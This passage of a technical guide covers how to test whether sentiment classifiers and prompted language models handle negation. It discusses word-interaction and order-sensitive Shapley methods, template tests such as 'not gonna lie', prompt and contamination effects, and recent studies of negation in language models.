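Pair scores are also symmetric. The score for "not" and "bad" is the same as for "bad" and "not", so it can't show which word changes the effect of the other. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) criticizes existing interaction methods for this and proposes directional scores. Symmetric scores can still help test how a classifier handles scope. In "It's not long, and it's funny", a classifier that does this well should have a strong interaction between "not" and "long" and a weak one between "not" and "funny".

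Integrated Hessians covers every pair in one calculation. It usually needs fewer than 300 sample points along the path, and Janizek and colleagues used 256 for SST. In a speed test with 500 inputs, they estimated that a sampling method based on Shapley values would have taken 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 cases.

### More words and larger groups

A 20-word sentence has 190 word pairs and 1,140 groups of three words. A 400-word review has 79,800 pairs and more than ten million groups of three. Kang and colleagues note that earlier methods for scoring groups of words could handle only about 20 words, which is enough for many SST sentences but not for full reviews.

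SPEX relies on most word combinations having almost no effect, and it can fail if many of them matter. It masks words in carefully chosen patterns, records the classifier's output for each, and uses those outputs to identify the few combinations that explain them. The main example is "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX finds that the two words affect the output together.

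SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about a tenth by training a set of decision trees to imitate the classifier on masked text, then reading the interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions tend to come with smaller ones among the same words. In tests on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX predicted DistilBERT's output on masked text better than an additive model did. Those tests measure how well the explanation matches the classifier, not whether the classifier handles negation correctly.

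A tester can also use a single number to measure how far a classifier is from additive. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) fits the best additive model to a network's outputs and reports the share of the variance that the model doesn't explain. It does this for features inside a network, but the same calculation works for words and gives zero for an additive classifier. The reversing classifier outputs 0 with neither "not" nor "ultimate", 0 with "not" alone, 2 with "ultimate" alone and −2 with both. These outputs have a variance of 2, and the best additive model leaves a variance of 1 unexplained, so half of the variance comes from the interaction between the two words.

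The search methods are worth their cost only when nobody knows which words interact, since the four-sentence test is enough for a suspected pair.

### Separate scores for presence and position

A pair score doesn't show whether word order matters. A classifier might reverse the sentiment of "bad" whenever "not" appears anywhere in the sentence, and the two words would still interact. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) addresses this by giving each word two scores, one for its presence and one for its position.

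A sentence of *n* words becomes a game with 2*n* players, because each word's presence and position count as separate players. Removing a word's presence replaces the word with a mask or a random word. Removing its position means it can swap places with any other word whose position is also missing. The Shapley formula then applies as before, with 2*n* in place of *n*. If the sentence is *a b c d* and only the positions of *a* and *b* remain, the possible orders are *a b c d* and *a b d c*. Another version of the method keeps *a* and *b* in sequence but allows the pair to appear anywhere in the sentence, so *c a b d* is also possible.

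Two hypothetical classifiers both score "bad" at −2, "not" at 0 and "not bad" at +2. The first reverses the score of "bad" only when "not" comes before it, so it scores "bad not" at −2. The second reverses the score wherever "not" appears, so it scores "bad not" at +2.

| Score for "not bad" | Reverses only if "not" comes first | Reverses wherever "not" appears |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of "not" | +1.83 | +2 |
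| Presence of "bad" | −0.17 | 0 |
| Position of "not" | +0.17 | 0 |
| Position of "bad" | +0.17 | 0 |

Ordinary Shapley values would be +2 and 0 for both classifiers. The position scores differ between the two, but they are small even for the classifier that depends completely on order. The position of "not" changes the classifier's score only if both words are already present and the position of "bad" is still free, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders in which the four players can enter. A small position score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores order, and it is safer to compare position scores between sentences or models.

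Lu and Datta first checked the method on networks trained to detect repeated symbols in sequences of eight, where the correct scores were known. The method's scores had a correlation with the correct scores of 0.97 for LSTMs and 0.96 for transformers, the type of network that includes BERT. The correlation was 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values, which don't include position scores. Adding position scores required about 2,400 evaluations per sequence instead of 330.

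### The "not gonna lie" test

Lu and Datta then tested four classifiers trained on SST-2: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and StructBERT, a variant of BERT whose early training includes exercises on word order. They built 3,072 sentences such as "The movie is not good." from a template with these slots:

- four determiners, four nouns such as "film", and two verbs, "is" and "was"
- "not", "never", "not that" or "never that" in half of the sentences, and "very", "pretty", "quite" or nothing in the other half
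- six adjectives: "good", "amazing", "great", "boring", "bad" and "disappointing"
- a full stop or an exclamation mark

All four classifiers scored 99% to 100% on both halves, but their position scores differed between "not bad" and "not good". The positions of the two words mattered for all four classifiers in "not bad". In "not good", they mattered less, and hardly at all for BERT and DistilBERT.

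Lu and Datta's explanation is that the classifier treats "not" as negative by itself, the shortcut that SST-2's labels seem to encourage. This shortcut gives the right label for "not good" wherever "not" appears, but not for "not bad". If the explanation is right, the classifier should also mistakenly score a favourable sentence lower when "not" comes after "good" and doesn't negate it.

To test this, they added one of five phrases to the end of each sentence that had no negation: "not gonna lie", "never gonna lie", "not as expected", "never as expected" or "not like the other". This gave 7,680 sentences, half of them positive, such as "The movie is good not gonna lie". They also made two control versions, one with a comma before the phrase and one with the phrase at the start.

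| Sentences | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, no negation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Template, negated | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase at the end, positive | 85% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase at the end, negative | 96% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Comma and phrase, positive | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Comma and phrase, negative | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
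| Phrase at the start, positive | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase at the start, negative | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BERT and DistilBERT had the smallest position scores for "not good", and they were the only two classifiers that failed when "not" came after the adjective. Accuracy on the template did not predict this difference between classifiers, and it gave no reason to test that word order.

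Adding a comma raised accuracy from about 85% to 96% for DistilBERT and 99% for BERT, although the words and their order stayed the same. The errors therefore can't be explained by the phrases simply being negative enough to outweigh "good". Accuracy was also much higher when the phrase was moved to the start, with the same words and no added comma, so word counting can't explain the errors either. The errors depend mainly on the cue coming directly after the adjective.

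These controls are also evidence against the simplest version of Lu and Datta's explanation. If "not" had the same negative effect everywhere, it would do as much harm at the start of a sentence as at the end. It should also have made negative sentences more negative, but BERT called 9% of them positive when the phrase was at the end. BERT may instead have applied the "not" backwards, treating "bad not" somewhat like "not bad". But the high position scores for "not bad" suggested that the order of the two words mattered.

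Neither control rules out the possibility that the classifier struggles with run-on sentences, because adding a comma to "The movie is good not gonna lie" or moving the phrase to the front also makes the sentence easier to read. Testing a phrase without a negation cue, as in "The movie is good to be honest", would separate the two explanations. If accuracy stayed near 100% on such sentences, the cue would be responsible for the errors.

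Lu and Datta don't give results for each phrase, so a single phrase could account for all the errors. Each phrase appears in 768 positive sentences, and a 15% error rate is about 576 errors. "Not as expected" is also less neutral than "not gonna lie", because it can suggest disappointment. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because the 3,072 sentences contain only 24 combinations of a negation and an adjective, all in the same sentence pattern.

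### Scrambled sentences

Position scores require predictions for text that nobody would write, such as "good the is movie not", often with some words masked. Lu and Datta accept this because they want to know how the classifier responds to word order, even outside normal language. But as with masked words, part of the score may measure the classifier's reaction to unfamiliar input. The tests with appended phrases have less of this problem, so their results are easier to trust than the scores that led to those tests.

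In *OrdShap*, Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) score each unit of text at every position it could occupy. They describe their method as the first to separate the effects of value and position, though Lu and Datta's method had already done something similar. An exact calculation for *n* units would have to cover 2ⁿ sets and *n*! orders, or about 3.7 billion combinations for ten words, so they estimate the scores from samples.

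DistilBERT's predictions hardly changed when whole sentences in IMDb reviews were moved around. Moving "not" within a sentence is a different test, because the effect of "not" depends on which word it precedes. OrdShap also summarizes whether a word matters more early or late in the text, but that summary would probably miss this effect. A tester could scramble the text less by moving only the negation cue and keeping the sentences that readers still find natural.

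## Testing a prompted language model

Most of the tests so far assume a classifier fine-tuned on SST. Many people now get sentiment labels from a general language model instead. They send it an instruction, such as "Label this review positive or negative", followed by the review, and read the label from its answer. The tests still work on such a system, but the tester first has to decide which answers to allow and how to turn them into scores.

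Asking the model to answer "positive" or "negative" is safer than asking it a yes-or-no question. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) tested language models with questions such as "Do you not agree with what X did?", to which "yes" can mean either "I agree" or "I do not agree". The average correlation between the models' yes-or-no answers and human judgements was 0.60 for plain questions and 0.25 for negative ones. When the models answered with labels or full sentences, the wording made little difference. With a question like "Is this review not positive?", a tester would therefore struggle to tell whether an error came from the negation in the question or the negation in the review.

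An open-weight model gives every possible next token a score. The log-odds are the score of "positive" minus the score of "negative" at the point where the label should appear. The model may be biased towards one of these words whatever the review contains, so zero isn't always a fair decision boundary. This bias doesn't affect the four-sentence interaction.

If a closed model returns only text, the tester can roughly estimate the log-odds of "positive" by repeating the request. For example, 18 "positive" answers out of 20 give log-odds of ln(18/2), or about 2.2, but 20 out of 20 gives no finite value. The tester can also ask for a rating on the 25-point scale that SST's raters used. If adding "not" to "terrible" raised the rating from 3 to 10, the tester could compare this change with the one in the human ratings.

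### Reviews the model may have seen

SST has been public since 2013, so its sentences and labels may be in a language model's training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls this contamination. *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that GPT-4o had probably seen SST's labels. Switching to the SST test set doesn't help, because the original treebank includes the test labels too.

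One check is to give the model the beginning of an SST sentence and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word, as *LatestEval* (2023) did with other benchmarks. A match suggests that the sentence was in the training data, but perhaps only in the original review, without SST's label. The lack of a match proves little, as *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) notes about a similar check. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) measures how predictable the test items are to the model and compares them with text it has memorised and text that wasn't in its training data. This requires token probabilities, which a closed model may not provide.

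Contamination doesn't always raise a score. The GPT-4 paper cites an OpenAI analysis in which the model did equally well on contaminated and uncontaminated problems. For a negation test, it is more useful to check whether accuracy drops on new text. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) compared programming problems published before and after the models' training data ended. A tester can do the same with film reviews published before and after a model's cut-off date. If important negations are as common in the new reviews as in the SST-2 development set, the tester will need about 900 sentences to find 100 of them. The tester should also compare accuracy on old and new sentences without negation, in case the new reviews are harder.

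Contrast edits also help check for memorization, because a model that repeats the label it remembers will be wrong once an edit has reversed the sentence's meaning. But deleting "not" from an SST sentence may leave a phrase that the treebank also labels, so it is safer to replace the negated word with an unusual one.

A language model may rate edits too highly when another language model wrote them. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote messages to reverse their sentiment, though few of the rewrites used negation. Human readers gave the rewrites average scores of 0.79 for how clearly the sentiment had changed and 0.68 for naturalness. Two versions of GPT-4 gave them 0.98 and 0.97.

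### The prompt as part of the classifier

A fine-tuned classifier receives only the review, but a prompted model also receives instructions and sometimes examples, so its score reflects both the model and the prompt. In Racharak and colleagues' test on 50 negated chat messages, pass rates varied with the number of examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
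| None | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| One | 44 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Several | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

One example seemed to help Gemini classify five more messages correctly, but most of that gain disappeared with several examples. Even the five-message gain could be due to chance. If the example corrected five answers and spoiled none, a split that one-sided would still happen about 6% of the time without any real effect. Smaller differences are even weaker evidence of an effect. GPT-4o's score on the unedited messages varied between 45 and 47 across rows of the results for a single prompt, although the rows appear to use the same 50 messages.

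Adding examples to the prompt can also make a model less accurate. In 2025, Wang and colleagues had language models rewrite SST-2 sentences. They found that accuracy on two other tasks tended to fall as they added examples, so they used none when measuring accuracy on SST-2. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports that simple prompts often work better than elaborate ones for judging opinions about particular product features.

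A prompt can also include a warning about negation. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tested adding a warning or a persona to prompts for reasoning about negation. Overall accuracy rose by up to 3.17 percentage points, but reordering the prompt without changing its meaning made the results unstable. A tester who adds a warning should also report the score without it, since most users won't include one.

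Trying many prompts and reporting the best inflates the score. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 90% and are tested on 50 sentences. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 96% on average. Prompts usually fail on many of the same sentences, so the real inflation is smaller. The tester should still choose the prompt on one set of sentences and measure accuracy on another. Running a few equivalent prompts, including one that lists the labels in the opposite order, shows how much the result depends on wording.

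### Salience without gradients

Closed models don't expose gradients, which rules out the gradient norm and integrated gradients. Word deletion, LIME and SHAP still work because they need only predictions. But if the model returns only a label, deleting most words doesn't change it, so those words get a score of zero. Asking the model for a rating or repeating each request gives finer scores but costs more, especially with LIME, which needs at least one request for every altered copy.

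Gradients are available for open-weight models, but the input contains the instructions as well as the review, so the words "positive" and "negative" in the instructions may also get high scores. A tester should keep the instructions fixed and mask or delete only words in the review.

Asking the model to explain its answer is no substitute for a salience map, because the model could write that "not" reverses "ultimate", as a person would, whatever calculation led to the label. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested the faithfulness of ChatGPT's explanations of sentiment labels and compared them with word deletion and LIME.

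Asking for an explanation before the label may change the label, because the explanation becomes part of the text from which the model produces it. An explanation written after the label can't have influenced it. In either case, the tester can use the explanation to make a prediction. If the explanation is that "not" reverses "ultimate", replacing "ultimate" with "worst" should make the next answer more favourable.

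### Recent results on sentiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how accurately a current language model labels negated SST sentences. In the closest study, Messerschmidt and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label 150,030 SST phrases and sentences, each at least 20 characters long, as negative, neutral or positive and to justify each label. They compared its labels with the human ratings.

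| Human rating | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 82.6% | 16.8% | 0.5% |
| Neutral | 25.1% | 68.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive | 5.0% | 31.3% | 63.6% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human ratings on 71% of the items. Only 6% of the disagreements were between positive and negative, and the rest involved the neutral label. A test with only positive and negative labels would therefore give a very different result.

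GPT-4o also rated the text more negatively than people did. It labeled 5.0% of the positive items negative, but only 0.5% of the negative items positive. A model that treated "not" as a sign of negative sentiment could produce this pattern, but so could one that treated any unpleasant subject that way. For example, GPT-4o labeled "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie" negative, although it contains no negation.

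Messerschmidt and colleagues read 457 of the items where GPT-4o and the human raters gave opposite labels, and found double negation in six. One was "Never seems hopelessly juvenile", which GPT-4o called positive. The human raters gave it an average of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the border between negative and neutral. GPT-4o's answer is at least as defensible as theirs. The two researchers who reviewed the 457 items sided with GPT-4o on 203 of them.

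Six cases out of 457 can't be read as an error rate for negation, because the researchers had no category for single negations and don't report how many negated items GPT-4o labelled correctly. A mistake on "has n't lost his touch" would have gone under another heading. Someone with GPT-4o's answers could count the correct labels by selecting the items with a negation cue and sorting them by importance.

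Racharak and colleagues tested negation directly, but on chat messages. The example they print changes "I'm so tired" to "I'm so not energetic", which should stay negative. A model that treated "not" as a negative word would pass that case. They don't report separate scores for edits that should change the label and edits that shouldn't, so their pass rates don't measure how often the models reversed sentiment correctly.

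*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) used 400 documents with marked negation scopes to test whether models could identify the scope. It did not test whether they could identify the sentiment.

### Sensitivity without accuracy

*How Language Models Process Negation* tests negation outside sentiment, and its results depend heavily on whether the measure is sensitivity or accuracy. Its 648 prompt pairs come from 162 questions, each written in four formats. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should lead to "frog", and the same prompt with "not" in place of "indeed" should lead to "dog".

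The six models have about seven billion parameters each and had received no training to follow instructions. Write Δ for the score of "dog" minus the score of "frog". The two measures are:

- Accuracy on negated prompts: the share of pairs in which Δ(negated) > 0.
- Sensitivity: the share of pairs in which Δ(negated) > Δ(plain).

Suppose Δ is −5 for the plain prompt and −1 for the negated one. The negation has shifted the model's output towards "dog", so the pair counts towards sensitivity, but the model still ranks "frog" higher. Sensitivity works like the direction score for contrast edits.

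The last column of the table gives accuracy on negated prompts after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Negated, later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
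| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

High sensitivity alone is weak evidence that a model understands "not". Anything that weakened the model's preference for "frog" would count as sensitivity, even if it did nothing specific to "dog". Better evidence comes from inside Llama and Mistral. For example, with "not gas", attention in the middle layers raised the score of "solid". In more than 80% of the examples, a language model checking the highest-scoring words found at least one related to the negated idea.

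The researchers attribute the low accuracy to attention in later layers, which favours words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "amphibian", even when "not" is present. To test this, they disabled attention from a chosen layer onward by letting each token draw information only from itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, so attention in those layers was causing some of the errors. About a third of the answers were still wrong, and the gain is probably exaggerated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy.

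Some of the original errors also came from the choice of answer words, because "dog" is only one of many animals that aren't amphibians. When the researchers averaged the scores of several correct and several incorrect answers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53% and 64% without any change to the models.

A sentiment test should report both measures too, again with separate scores for negated praise and negated criticism.

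### Repeating the original answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tests newer models, including two closed ones, on questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" The researchers built 105,048 pairs from six existing benchmarks, two of which use images. They used "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means" as negation cues, and kept half the pairs for testing.

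A model failed if it answered the original question correctly and then gave the same answer to the negated one. Average failure rates ranged from 37.4% for the largest Gemma 3 model to 71.1% for Llama 3.1. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this pattern varied. The researchers traced the failures in one Gemma model to a correction that was too weak. Negation reduced one attention head's focus on the words that pointed to the original answer. This focus fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed.

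A model may also repeat some answers because the negated questions are strange. Given "What is not the capital of India?", it might treat "not" as a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. The researchers used a language model to check that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but told it not to reject them for being unusual.

Naming a city that is not the capital of India is a different task from choosing a sentiment label. Thousands of cities would be correct, and the model has to produce one of them even though the question strongly suggests New Delhi. A sentiment prompt lists the possible labels, and if there are only two, ruling out one leaves the other. The negation is also in the question about India itself, whereas in sentiment classification it is in the text being judged.

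Classifying sentiment has its own difficulties, such as deciding how positive "not terrible" is, or which words "not" applies to in a long review. A model could therefore do well on one task and badly on the other. The six open-weight models got 42% to 55% of negated prompts wrong, and models repeated 37% to 71% of answers, but neither range is an error rate for sentiment.

The link with confidence may still apply to sentiment. If a model has memorized the label of an SST sentence, it could keep giving that label after an edit reverses the meaning, much as it still produces "New Delhi" after "not". A tester can check this by sorting edited pairs by the model's confidence in the original label and seeing whether the failure rate rises with confidence.
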